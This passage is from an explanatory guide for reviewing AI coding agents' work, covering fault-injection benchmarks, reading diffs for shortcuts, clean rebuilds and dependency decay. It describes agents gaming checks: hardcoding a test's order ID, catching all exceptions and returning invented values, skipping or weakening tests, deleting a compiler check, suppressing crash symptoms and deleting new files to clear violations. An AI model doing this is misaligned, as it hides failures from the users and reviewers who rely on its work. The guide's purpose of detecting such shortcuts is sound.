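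Both studies interfered with the agents' tool calls, but they used different mixes of faults. Rabanser and colleagues selected 20% of calls for a fault, and Gupta selected 17.5% in the medium setting.

| Fault | Share in Rabanser and colleagues | Share in Gupta's medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | 25% |
| Server error | 25% | not included |
| Refusal because of too many requests (a rate limit) | 20% | 25% |
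| Network failure | 15% | not included |
| Incomplete response | 5% | 20% |
| Malformed response | 3% | not included |
| Empty response | 2% | not included |
| Changed data structure | tested separately | 15% |
| Out-of-date data | not included | 15% |

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the data and tools. Their mild level only renames fields. The medium level, which they used, also changes the format of dates, times and numbers (14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, for example) and wraps responses in an extra layer. The severe level adds abbreviations, irrelevant text and deeper structural changes. To vary the instructions, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

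Most models scored close to the maximum under tool faults and format changes. Rewording the instructions had more varied effects, with pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures better than changes in phrasing. The faults may have been milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. On that reading, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls would return a fault to the agent. The researchers also caution that their format changes leave out common events such as a database migration or a new version of an online service.

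Gupta altered the task descriptions and judged each attempt by its final result. One task asks the agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. An attempt succeeds if Bob ends up with a confirmed seat on the $300 flight instead of the $500 one, whatever actions the agent took. Two descriptions of the same task should lead to equivalent final states, a rule Gupta calls an action metamorphic relation.

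With Gemini, the pass rate fell from 96.88% on the original descriptions (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.12% at the medium level (19 failures in 160). A gap that size would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they repeat the same 20 tasks. The evidence for a difference between individual faults is even weaker. Agents passed 93.75% of runs with only rate limits (5 failures in 80) and 98.75% of runs with only timeouts (1 failure in 80).

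*ReliabilityBench* also shows why a list of the changes tested is more informative than a perturbation level. The level is a single number, the sum of the weights of the changes applied. It is 0.1 for light, 0.2 for medium and 0.3 for a heavy level that Gupta defined but did not run. In the formal definition, the light level only replaces words with synonyms, but in the experiments it also changes date formats and the order of the instructions. A reader who knew only that an agent had passed at level 0.1 couldn't tell which changes it had handled.

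### From the agent to the work it leaves

Both studies mostly disturb the agent while it works, whereas brittleness concerns the code, report or setting it leaves behind. An agent that retries a search after a timeout may still write a program that crashes at its first timeout, so a buyer can't use either study's scores to judge whether the agent's finished code will last.

The lists of faults carry over well, because the finished program will meet many of the same faults. The sales report may have to wait for a slow order server or read a date in a new format. An incomplete response is especially dangerous, because a report based on only 400 of 800 orders can look normal. The program should stop or warn that orders are missing. Judging by the final state also carries over, since the sales team cares whether the figures are right, not which date library produced them.

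Rewording the request shows whether the agent would have produced different work for a user who phrases things differently, which matters when a team is choosing an agent. A team deciding whether to accept a finished repair can instead keep the code fixed and vary the conditions around it. These tests don't require running the agent again, so they often take few resources.

### Is the list arbitrary?

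Evaluators can influence the result through the conditions they choose. They could fail almost any program by adding enough unlikely events, or let one pass by leaving out the condition that breaks it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reflect subjective choices, and the share of incomplete responses is 5% in one of the two studies and 20% in the other.

The admission tests rule out many unfair conditions, and basing candidates on records gives others a way to challenge the list. The evaluator should also fix the list before seeing the work. These steps don't make the weights objective, but the evaluator can check whether the weights affect the ranking. In the sales-report example, the month-first reader does at least as well as the agent's repair under every condition, so no choice of weights can put the repair ahead. The month-first reader overtakes the reader with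 the missing library only if the weight for a fresh machine is more than 0.36 times the weight for reseller orders, which means more than 0.18 if reseller orders have a weight of 0.50. The retailer can decide whether a fresh machine should have that much weight by asking how soon it expects to replace the current one.

The remaining risk is leaving out a condition, which gives it a weight of zero. Honest reporting therefore means naming the conditions tested and not calling the program robust in general.

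### Fitting the work to a published list

Once the list is published, developers, or a training process that rewards passing, may fit agents' work to the listed conditions, just as the sales-report agent fitted its repair to one order. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can game their metrics and gain a false sense of security. They recommend replacing fixed sets of tests with benchmarks that generate new variations, for instance by renaming fields or changing how likely each fault is.

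This suggests publishing the types of condition but withholding the individual cases. A developer may know that the tests will include new reseller orders. If the tester draws order numbers and dates at random after the work is finished, a special line of code for each order won't help, and the simplest way to pass is to read the dates correctly. A developer might make a program handle every timeout because timeouts were on the list, but fitting the work to a whole type of condition in this way is often what the user wants.

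The work may improve only on the listed types while the others get worse or are ignored. Fresh cases can't reveal this because they come from the same list. The evaluator can keep a few admissible types unpublished and compare the results. If agents pass 95% of tests on the published types and 70% on equally difficult unpublished ones, they have probably learned the list. Once an unpublished type becomes known, the evaluator needs a replacement, and recent incidents are a good source.

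## Reading the change for shortcuts

Once the list of conditions is ready, a reviewer can save time by reading the change before running anything. Many shortcuts are visible in the code, and each one shows which condition is most likely to break it.

Reviewers usually see a change as a diff, a list of the lines that the agent removed and added. Review tools tend to sort it by file name, so a skipped test may appear a long way from the code it used to check. It is better to read in this order:

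1. Deleted files and functions. Find out whether anything still needs them.
2. Tests, and the settings for tests, builds, type checkers and linters (programs that flag suspicious code). Look for checks that the agent removed, skipped or loosened.
3. New error handlers and default values. Work out what a user would see if the operation failed.
4. Fixed values in the new code. Compare them with the values in the failing test and the bug report.
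5. The place where the fault began, which may be far from where the program stopped. See whether the change affects it.
6. The tests that the agent wrote.

A suspicious line isn't proof of a shortcut, but a probe (a small experiment) can usually show within a few minutes whether it is one. Reading the change misses some faults, such as code that depends on a library that exists only on the agent's machine.

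### Hardcoded special cases

The first of the agent's edits to the sales report would look like this:

```python
# Before
day = parse_date(order["date"])

# After
if order["id"] == 10482:
    day = date(2026, 3, 14)
else:
    day = parse_date(order["date"])
```

The developer's test passes because order 10482 is the only one it includes with the reseller's date format. The next order in that format breaks the report.

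The usual sign of a shortcut is a value in the new code that also appears in the test, the bug report or the error message. Some shortcuts are harder to spot. The agent may store the expected answers in a table, or write a text pattern so narrow that only the test's input fits it. Code can also check whether a test tool is running and behave differently if it is, which a repair almost never needs to do.

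A reviewer can probe for a special case by changing a detail of the failing test that shouldn't matter, such as the order number. The code may check for the date instead, so the reviewer can then change the date to 15.03.2026 and update the expected answer. Neither probe would expose the month-first date reader from the previous section, which contains no suspicious constant.

### Suppressed errors

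The agent's second edit replaced unreadable dates with today's date:

```python
# Before
day = parse_date(order["date"])

# After
try:
    day = parse_date(order["date"])
except Exception:
    day = date.today()
```

If code hides its errors, a test that only requires the program to finish will pass on any input. The code goes wrong when an ordinary operation fails, for instance because a date is unreadable, a server is slow or a password has expired. One sign is the phrase `except Exception`, which catches almost every kind of error, including unforeseen programming mistakes. Other signs are an empty handler, a default of zero or an empty list, and a success message in the code that handles failure. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a method for auditing AI-written code, gives the example of a function that saves data and returns the status "ok" even if the save failed.

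In January 2026, Columbia DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, reported on more than 15 applications its researchers had built with five coding agents and app-building tools. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One application was a journal with a button that was supposed to write a short AI summary of the day's entry. The agent had put in a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so every call to the AI service failed and the user saw the canned text "Today was a good day". In another example from the journal, the code recorded the error only in the developer console, while the user's screen still showed "Generating…".

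Strictly speaking, the canned summary was wrong from the first day, though it could have fooled anyone who tried the button after a good day. With a valid key, the same fallback would have been brittle, because the summaries would have been real until the service first went down. Columbia DAPLab lists suppressed errors among its three main findings and gives cases that illustrate the pattern, but it doesn't report how often they occurred.

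In a rough comparison by Parris, a scanner for patterns of concealed failure found 0.435 serious instances per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 per file in 955 files by people. Parris built the scanner and is the paper's only author, and the scanner rates how the code looks without checking whether it fails. A language model given the same job reported only one finding for every 44 from the scanner. Parris takes this as evidence that models overlook such code, but it could also mean that the scanner raises many false alarms. Until someone checks the findings by hand, a clean report from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a change hides no errors.

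To test the change, a reviewer can make the operation fail on purpose, for example by giving the report the date "banana" or disconnecting the journal from the network, and look at what the user sees.

### Disabled and weakened checks

The third edit skipped the slow test:

```python
# Before
def test_february_replay():
    assert replay("2026-02") == saved_totals

# After
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="too slow")
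def test_february_replay():
    assert replay("2026-02") == saved_totals
```

A skipped test can't fail, so the suite passes now and will still pass if a later edit breaks the handling of old orders. An agent can get the same result less openly by replacing `== 1840` with `is not None`, by allowing a larger rounding error, or by removing a test from the list that continuous integration runs. Comments such as `# noqa` and `# type: ignore` silence a linter or a type checker on a single line.

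To check whether the agent weakened tests or settings to make its code pass, a reviewer can restore the old ones and run them on the new code. The reviewer can also compare how many tests ran and how many were skipped before and after the change. An old test may fail for a good reason if the requirement has changed, but the agent should then have explained why.

Suppressing a warning is less worrying when the agent discloses it. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't clear a type error without changing how the program behaves, it adds a `@ts-expect-error` comment. The agent marks real bugs for a person to review and explains the cases where the code is valid. The type checker also reports an error if the comment remains after the original error is gone, so an outdated comment is unlikely to go unnoticed. Nobody appears to have published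 how often agents' changes suppress lint warnings or override type checks, so a reviewer has no basis for assuming that this is rare.

Agents can also disable checks inside the product itself. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 98 development goals taken from the histories of seven open-source projects, with each agent building on its own earlier code. One project was nushell, a program for typing commands to a computer. Its compiler had to reject `break`, the instruction that leaves a loop, when it appeared outside a loop. The developers checked for this with a function, `is_in_loop()`, and ignored the resulting error in one situation known to cause false alarms. The agent deleted `is_in_loop()` and made the compiler ignore the error in every block of code.

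The tests still passed because a fallback in another function happened to catch the misplaced `break`. The compiler now relied on that fallback and would have broken if anyone had removed it. The written requirements also called for the deleted function, so later work might well have needed it. A reviewer could have found the problem by searching the requirements for the function's name, or by temporarily disabling the fallback and rerunning the tests.

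Deng and colleagues call this a recurring pattern but don't count how often it occurs. On their benchmark, agents scored above 80% at adding features without breaking old ones when each task started from the developers' code. When agents had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.03%. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the drop. In the runs that Deng and colleagues analysed most closely, an AI reviewer attributed about 57% of the events in chains of failures to ordinary mistakes in logic.

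### Fixes that remove only the symptom

Suppose the sales report crashes on orders that have no customer. The real fault is in an earlier step, which loses any customer whose name contains an accent.

```python
# Before
name = order.customer.name

# After
if order.customer is None:
    continue
name = order.customer.name
```

The instruction `continue` skips to the next order. A test that looks for a crash now passes, but the report leaves out every sale to customers with names like José or Zoë. The loss grows as the retailer gains such customers. To check the repair, a reviewer should compare the number of orders that go in with the number that come out. The reviewer should also trace the missing value back to the step that lost it and see whether the agent changed anything there.

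Agents that repair the Linux kernel often stop a crash without making the same repair as the developers. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 kernel bugs that an automated tester had found by generating unusual inputs. They gave agents the crash report and a program that triggered the crash, then ran that program 25 times on each repaired kernel. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of its repairs both stopped the crash and matched the developers' own.

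The true share of sound repairs lies between those two figures. A language model compared the repairs with the developers' and accepted only those with the same structure and logic, so it would have rejected a good repair of a different design. Huang and colleagues describe three common types of bad repair. Some return early, so that the kernel never reaches the check that failed. Others replace a bad value with a valid-looking one when they should report an error. The third type stops the crash but leaves related data inconsistent. They don't report how common each type was.

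One of their experiments suggests that a narrow check encourages such repairs. When agents using Gemini 3 Pro could test whether their repair had stopped the crash, the share of crashes stopped rose from 58.11% to 75.03%, but the share of repairs matching the developers' rose only from 15.04% to 15.29%. Without this feedback, about a quarter of the repairs that stopped a crash matched the developers'. At that rate, the 17-point gain would have included about 4 points of matching repairs. Some of the additional repairs may have been sound without matching, but Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to suppressed crashes, and the figures fit that explanation.

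Security repairs can also pass tests without removing the vulnerability. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 security failures that tests had missed. In the most common type, agents often renamed variables or added length checks but left the dangerous call unchanged. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents do this.

The crudest way to remove a symptom is to delete the feature that shows it, as the early repair tools did. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes, such as a data module that used code from the web pages. Each of three Claude models then reviewed every change five times and tried to fix any problems. The largest, Fable 5.1, removed the violations in 80% of its 125 runs. In 44 runs, or 35% of the total, it did so by removing new work, usually by deleting a file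 that the proposed change had added. The two smaller models did this in 31 and 13 runs.

The agents in this experiment couldn't compile code or run tests, which may have made deletion more attractive. Wynter's company also sells a checker that the paper evaluates, and the count includes every deleted new file, whether or not the feature needed it. Still, listing the deleted files takes almost no effort, and a reviewer should do it by comparing the result with the version the agent started from. A comparison with the project's main version would miss these deletions because the new files were never in it.

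### Tests the agent wrote

Agents often add their own tests, and a long list of new tests can make a change look well checked. But a test is only as good as its assertion, the line that compares the program's result with the expected result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) sorts the assertions in agents' tests into eight types. The examples below apply these types to the sales report.

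| What the test checks | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Build the report and stop | Weak |
| That a result exists | The report isn't empty | Weak |
| That something is true or false | `report.is_valid()` is true | Weak |
| That one part called another | The program called the email function | Weak |
| That the output matches a saved copy | The report is the same as last time | Weak |
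| A particular value | Revenue for 14 March is €250 | Strong |
| An error, a type or an item in a list | An unreadable date raises a date error | Strong |
| At least two of the strong types | Both of the above | Strong |

The agent's repair to the sales report would pass tests of the first four types even on the day it put a March sale in April. A saved copy is more useful than its rating suggests if it came from a version people trusted, but worthless if the agent made it from its own faulty output.

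Banik and colleagues applied the scheme to 86,156 changes to test files, which came from 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) by five coding agents. They found weak assertions or none in 80.2% of the changes. That figure overstates the problem, since an agent may add a few lines to a file that already has good assertions. Among new test files, which allow a fairer comparison, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

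The data cover December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better or worse. The researchers' program identifies assertions by their wording, and its results matched those of human readers on 86.7% of a sample. It can't determine whether a strong assertion checks the right thing. This limitation matters because, in earlier experiments that Banik and colleagues cite, language models often wrote assertions that recorded what a program did, including its faults, instead of what it should do.

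A reviewer can quickly check an agent's tests by running the new tests against the old code. If they all pass, they don't detect the fault that the agent was asked to repair. Another quick check is to break the new code on purpose, for example by adding a day to every date. If all the tests still pass, none of them checks dates. Working out one expected value by hand from the requirement is also worthwhile.

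### What experienced maintainers reject

Experienced reviewers turn down many changes that pass their tests, though often for reasons unrelated to brittleness. The evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes by five models, without telling them which changes came from AI.

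The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgement. METR measured that inconsistency by also showing them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those.

Maintainers could give three reasons for a rejection:

- Poor code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. This is mostly a matter of style. The code may run for years, although it can slow down later edits.
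- A failure of core functionality, meaning that the change doesn't resolve the issue or contains bugs. This category can include brittle work, along with work that was wrong from the start.
- Damage to other code. This is a regression that the benchmark's tests missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The rejection rate can't be used to estimate how much of agents' work is brittle, because it includes complaints about style and leaves out any brittle changes that the maintainers accepted. The maintainers couldn't run the tests during the review, and nobody tried the changes under new conditions.

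METR adds that the models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise after feedback, and that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance can be much higher in ordinary use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by people. Those contributors chose what to submit and could respond to objections.

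A reviewer can use METR's categories to separate "this is untidy" from "this will fail when the next order arrives". Otherwise, an agent given a long list of comments may tidy the names and leave the special case in place.

### When a guard is justified

Good programmers also catch errors and write special cases. A sales program may need a different tax rate for orders after 1 July, and a web page should still load when its weather panel can't reach the forecast. Parris accepts that some code is meant to keep running after a failure. A rule against every error handler and fixed value would reject sound work and lead reviewers to ignore its warnings.

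The nushell developers' own fix made the compiler ignore the loop error in one situation. This special case was defensible because it covered a single known false alarm, while the agent's version silenced the error everywhere. Several features help to distinguish a defensible special case from a shortcut.

| Question | Justified guard | Concealed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the case come from? | The requirement, or a known fact such as a new tax rate | The failing test or the one crash that somebody reported |
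| How much does it catch? | One named error from one operation | Any error from a long stretch of code |
| What does it return? | A correct value, or a clear sign that there is none | An invented value that looks real |
| Who finds out? | Someone who can act on it | Nobody, or only a log that nobody reads |
| Does a test cover it? | A test causes the failure and checks the response | The tests cover only success |

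The position of a guard also matters. The review guidelines in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, advise programmers to catch expected failures at the correct layer of the program and not to suppress unexpected ones. In the sales report, the date reader can detect a bad date but has no way to determine whether the sales team would prefer a late report or an incomplete one, so it should pass the error up to the part of the program that produces the report. Handlers scattered through the lower layers also make later edits harder.

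No single answer in the table is enough to judge a change. The weather panel can go blank without alerting anyone, because a visitor can see that the forecast is missing and loses little. A payment program needs to raise an alarm even if its handler is narrow and well tested. A labelled stopgap may be acceptable for a few days but would be a poor permanent repair.

The value the code returns is often the best guide. If the journal had shown the first line of the entry under the words "Summary unavailable", the user would have had something useful and known that the service had failed. "Today was a good day" looked like a real summary, so the user had no reason to report a fault. When a reviewer can't decide about a guard, the agent or its user should be able to name the requirement that calls for it. If the guard is there only to make a test pass, it should be removed.

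## Rebuilding the software in a clean environment

A reviewer who reads a change carefully can still miss what the code needs from the machine where the agent wrote it. To find these dependencies, the reviewer has to rebuild the software in a clean environment, a fresh machine or container with only what the delivered instructions install. A container is an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer, and a reviewer can create one in seconds and delete it afterwards.

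### Six kinds of dependence

The sales report could depend on the agent's machine in six common ways. Each stays hidden until a particular event exposes it, and the team considers only the events covered by its list of future conditions.

| Dependence | Example in the sales report | Event that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared package | The date library is on the agent's machine but missing from the instructions | Somebody installs the report on another machine |
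| Unpinned version | The instructions install the newest version of the date library, whatever it is | The library's maintainers change how it reads dates, and somebody reinstalls the report |
| Absolute path | The program loads its email template from `/home/agent/report/` | Somebody moves the folder or uses another account |
| Cached file | The program reads exchange rates that an earlier run saved | Somebody clears the cache |
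| Credential | The email password exists only in the developer's login session | The nightly timer runs the program under its own account |
| Time zone | The program converts the time of each order to the machine's local time | The retailer moves the program to a server in another time zone |

Most of these events stop the program with an error, but a change of time zone can silently alter the figures. An order placed in Berlin at 00:30 on 1 April falls at 22:30 on 31 March in UTC, which many servers use. After the move, the report would count that sale in March.

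If the rebuild fails because a credential is missing, the instructions should name the credential that the user has to supply. Putting the password in the code would also make the rebuild pass, but it would reveal the password to everyone who can read the code. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala found 74 live credentials in pull requests by coding agents. People had introduced about two-thirds of them, and reviewers and security tools had missed 81% before the code was merged.

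### The rebuild in order

1. Start a fresh container with the same operating system as the live machine. Add only the programming language and its package manager (the program that downloads and installs libraries). Don't reuse the agent's container, which may hold packages that it installed by hand.
2. Take the code from the repository, because the agent's working folder may contain extra files. Follow the delivered instructions exactly. If you need a command that they don't mention, the rebuild has failed.
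3. Turn off caches so that the package manager downloads everything again. A saved copy can hide the disappearance of a package from the internet.
4. Use a different user account, directory and time zone.
5. Disconnect the network after installation. A program that downloads a missing file on its first run will now stop. If the program needs an outside service, as the sales report needs the order server, give it a local stand-in.
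6. Run the tests, then run the program once in the normal way. Check that as many tests ran as on the agent's machine, because some test suites skip a test if its package is missing.
7. Repeat the process in a second fresh container with the newest versions that the declared ranges allow. If only this run fails, the work is sound today but the next update may break it.

Some projects come with a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container with the widely used tool Docker. For these, two commands cover most of the steps:

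```
docker build --no-cache --pull -t clean-check .
docker run --rm --network none --user 1234 -e TZ=JST-9 clean-check pytest
```

The first command builds the container without reusing saved steps. The second runs the tests with no network access, under an unfamiliar user account, and with the time zone set to Japan's.

The date reader with the missing library, from the earlier comparison of three repairs, would fail as soon as it ran. The month-first reader would pass all seven steps because its fault is in the code, which a rebuild doesn't change. A rebuild also can't check the settings of a live service, which need separate tests.

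A failed rebuild isn't always the agent's fault. In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) tried to rebuild old versions of projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for crashes in open-source software. Of the 2,451 failed builds they tried to repair, 286 later succeeded without any repair. They also reran 49 builds that had succeeded after a repair, each with and without the repair, and 25 succeeded both ways. A reviewer should therefore retry a failed rebuild once, then rebuild the version from before the agent's change. If the old version fails in the same way, the agent probably didn't cause the problem.

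The check is usually quick. Nourry and Higo's 14,159 attempts took about 1,894 hours of computing, or 8 minutes each on average, although 174 took at least an hour.

### How often agents' projects run as delivered

For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. They asked for complete projects that would be "100% reproducible" in a clean environment, then tried each project on a cloud machine that they reset after every test. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without help. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

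Most of the failures had little to do with the machine. Of the 95 projects that failed, 50 contained ordinary code errors, such as uninitialised variables or malformed build files, and 16 were too malformed to attempt. Only 10, about 3% of all the projects, failed because of a missing package, and another four conflicted with the system. The number of machine-related failures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted wrong assumptions about file locations as code errors. Even so, most of the failed projects would probably have failed on any machine, so they weren't brittle successes.

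The study did not compare the agents' projects with people's, which also often fail. *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability* (2017) reports that more than 38% of over 7,000 Java projects from GitHub failed to build, most often because of their dependencies. The agents' Java projects failed more often, at 56%, but the tests differed. The agents' projects had to run, not just build, and they were new, while some of the GitHub projects were years old.

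Vangala and colleagues also report that the running programs loaded 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had listed. Most of this difference is normal, because a package manager also installs the packages that a requested package needs, and then the packages that those need. This process, called transitive installation, would also happen if a person had written the list. In one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages and the program loaded 52.

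The size of the growth is also uncertain. The 13.5 is the average of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, but a chart in the same paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5.

The machine-learning project had a fault that the average doesn't show. Its code used numpy, a library for numerical work, but the agent hadn't declared it. The project still ran because the declared packages install numpy for their own use. If they ever stop doing so, the project will break. This brittle success passes a clean rebuild, so a reviewer should also compare the packages the code imports with the declared list.

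### Declared, installed and traced packages

In October 2026, two members of the same group published a larger study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026). Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each attempted 50 tasks in each of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C++), which produced 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated every task twice in each language, bringing the total to 1,000. The containers held little more than the language and its tools.

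The study separates three layers of packages:

- Declared packages are those in the agent's first dependency file.
- Installed packages are those that the package manager lists after the final installation.
- Traced packages are those whose files the program opens while it runs.

Suppose an agent declares only pandas, a library for handling tables. Python's package manager also installs five packages that pandas needs: numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. The declared layer therefore has one package and the installed layer has six. The trace records which of these packages the program opens.

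Vangala and Malik call a package hidden if the program loads it but the agent didn't declare it. Many hidden packages are harmless to the person running the program. The three most common in Python were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, all of which are installed automatically with pandas. The agents still disobeyed the prompt, which asked them to list transitive packages too, and a security check that relied on their lists would miss these packages.

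Unneeded packages are a clearer fault, because each one can change or disappear. On tasks the researchers judged solvable with the language's built-in tools, Claude Code still declared an outside package about 92% of the time.

The best evidence of dependence on a machine comes from C++, where programs often use libraries that belong to the operating system. Claude Code failed on its first attempt at 32 of the 50 C++ tasks. In 28 of those failures, it had assumed the machine already had a system library, such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. Codex made this mistake in 5 of its 28 failures and Gemini in none of its 10. The agents fixed all 33 of these failures once they saw the error message.

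Feedback helped in the other languages too. After at most ten rounds of error messages, each agent had at least 94% of its projects running in every language. It therefore makes sense to let an agent see the errors from a clean rebuild before a person reviews the work. The reviewer should then use a new container, because the agent may have fixed the old one by hand. Vangala and Malik also suggest rewarding correct dependency files during training.

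### How far the agents agree, and whether they have improved

Agents often chose very different packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik measured agreement by dividing the number of packages that two agents both declared by the number that either declared. The lowest average was 7%, for Codex and Gemini in JavaScript. Agreement was highest in Python, but no pair of agents reached 50%. Claude Code never declared the same set of packages across its three attempts at any task.

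Two dependency lists can differ and both be right, since two good programs can use different libraries to produce a PDF. But when the lists differ, checking one version's packages is little help in judging another. If a user asks the agent to write the project again, somebody has to repeat the dependency check and the rebuild.

The paper's abstract states that newer agents show no meaningful improvement, but the study doesn't compare them with older ones. The two studies' first-attempt results are mixed where both report a figure.

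| Agent and language | Ran as delivered, 2025 study | Ran on first attempt, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Python | 80% | 86% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 60% | 96% |
| Claude Code, Java | 80% | 18% |
| Codex, Python | 88% | 88% |
| Codex, JavaScript | 54% | 88% |
| Gemini, Python | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini, JavaScript | 71% | 84% |

The tasks, prompts and starting machines differed, so we can't tell from these figures whether the agents got better or worse. Gemini is unlikely to have lost two-thirds of its ability in Python within a year.

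### What one traced run can't show

A trace covers only the part of the program that runs. Vangala and Malik give the example of a program that uses one library when the user types `--matrix` and another for `--json`. A trace of the first command would make the second library look unnecessary. Similarly, a trace of the sales report on an ordinary night would miss a library that the program loads only to send an alert about an unreadable date. Vangala and Malik assume that such cases are rare but don't measure how often they occur.

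Tracing also misses some C++ libraries that are compiled into the program, leaving no separate file to open. One of them, nlohmann_json, appears in 65 successful projects and heads the list of supposedly unneeded C++ packages. A reviewer who suspects that a package is unnecessary should remove it, rebuild the software and run all the tests, including those for rare errors.

### How builds decay

Software that builds today may not build next year, even if nobody edits it. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still worked. Among Docker's official images, which experts maintain, the rate was 88%.

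If the 28% loss had built up steadily over two years, about 1.4% of the builds still working would have failed each month. A team can use this as a first guess at the monthly chance of failure in the cost rule. Such a failure matters only when somebody has to rebuild, because an installed copy can keep running long after its recipe has stopped working.

Phone apps have lasted somewhat better. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of open-source Android apps from 2018 to 2026, all of which the app store F-Droid had already rebuilt successfully. They succeeded with 83.7%, and older versions failed more often. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failures, and missing source code another 10%. Most users would probably do worse, because the researchers put a lot of effort into recreating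 the original operating system and version of Java.

Pinning the source code to one version isn't enough to prevent decay. Nourry and Higo did this for every OSS-Fuzz case, but 69.7% still failed. Common causes included deleted package versions and retired base images (the ready-made systems on which containers build). The figure overstates decay because it includes faults in the researchers' own infrastructure. Nourry and Higo found no sign that older cases were harder to repair, which is compatible with the F-Droid result that older versions fail more often.

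A fourth study, *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026), lacks that starting point, so some of the Dockerfiles it tested may never have worked. Solarin could build an image from only 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile.

A build can also succeed but produce software that differs from the original. Malka and colleagues compared the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals, and only 70 had exactly the same versions. In half of the rebuilt images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Whoever checks the work therefore has to run the tests even after a successful build.

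### What pinning prevents and what it costs

A team can prevent this drift by pinning each dependency to an exact version, usually with a lock file that records the version of every package, including those that its dependencies need. Without pins, a project may accept a range of versions. In npm, JavaScript's package manager, `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. By convention, maintainers increase the first number when a change could break other programs, but they don't always do so.

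Agents often don't specify exact versions of the outside software they use. Sakib and colleagues examined 4,022 agent pull requests that changed sensitive files, such as build settings and Dockerfiles, and found at least one security concern in 38.9% of the pull requests. Of these concerns, 82.3% involved how outside software was obtained, mostly unpinned installations and version labels that can later point to different software. Language models flagged the concerns. In a sample that people checked, about 91% of the flags were right, but the models had missed about 22% of the real problems.

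Pins stop surprise updates, including malicious ones, but they also keep out security fixes. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm projects. When projects pinned the packages they named directly, the average number of outdated packages rose from 5.96 to 8.78, and average exposure to security flaws, by the study's measure, rose from 2.13 to 2.70. The simulation assumes that nobody updates a pin by hand, so a careful team would do better. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of Java libraries, estimates that 10% of library upgrades could have fixed security flaws if the developers had pinned fresh versions.

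Pinning only the direct packages gives little protection in a large project, because the packages beneath them can still change. According to estimates by He and colleagues, pinning them slightly increases exposure to malicious updates in projects with more than 498 packages, because of the way npm chooses versions. A lock file fixes the versions of all packages for a finished application, but npm ignores a library's lock file when another project installs the library. If an agent has written a library, a rebuild with the newest allowed versions is therefore closer to what users will get.

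A pin can also prevent installation. If the package's host deletes version 1.2.3, a project pinned to 1.2.3 can't install it, while a project that accepts a range of versions may install 1.2.4 instead. This may be one reason Malka and colleagues found that the usual advice for Dockerfiles, much of it about pinning, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether builds still worked. They still recommend pinning where possible, though not as a guarantee.

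### Pins, scheduled updates and periodic rebuilds

Teams that pin dependency versions can update them on a regular schedule and run the tests each time. They can also repeat the clean rebuild periodically, even if nothing has changed.

| Practice | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pins | Updates that arrive without warning | Security flaws stay, and a pinned version may disappear |
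| Scheduled updates | Old flaws, and a large backlog of updates | An update may break behaviour that no test covers |
| Periodic clean rebuilds | Discovering in an emergency that the software no longer builds | Somebody still has to repair a failed build |

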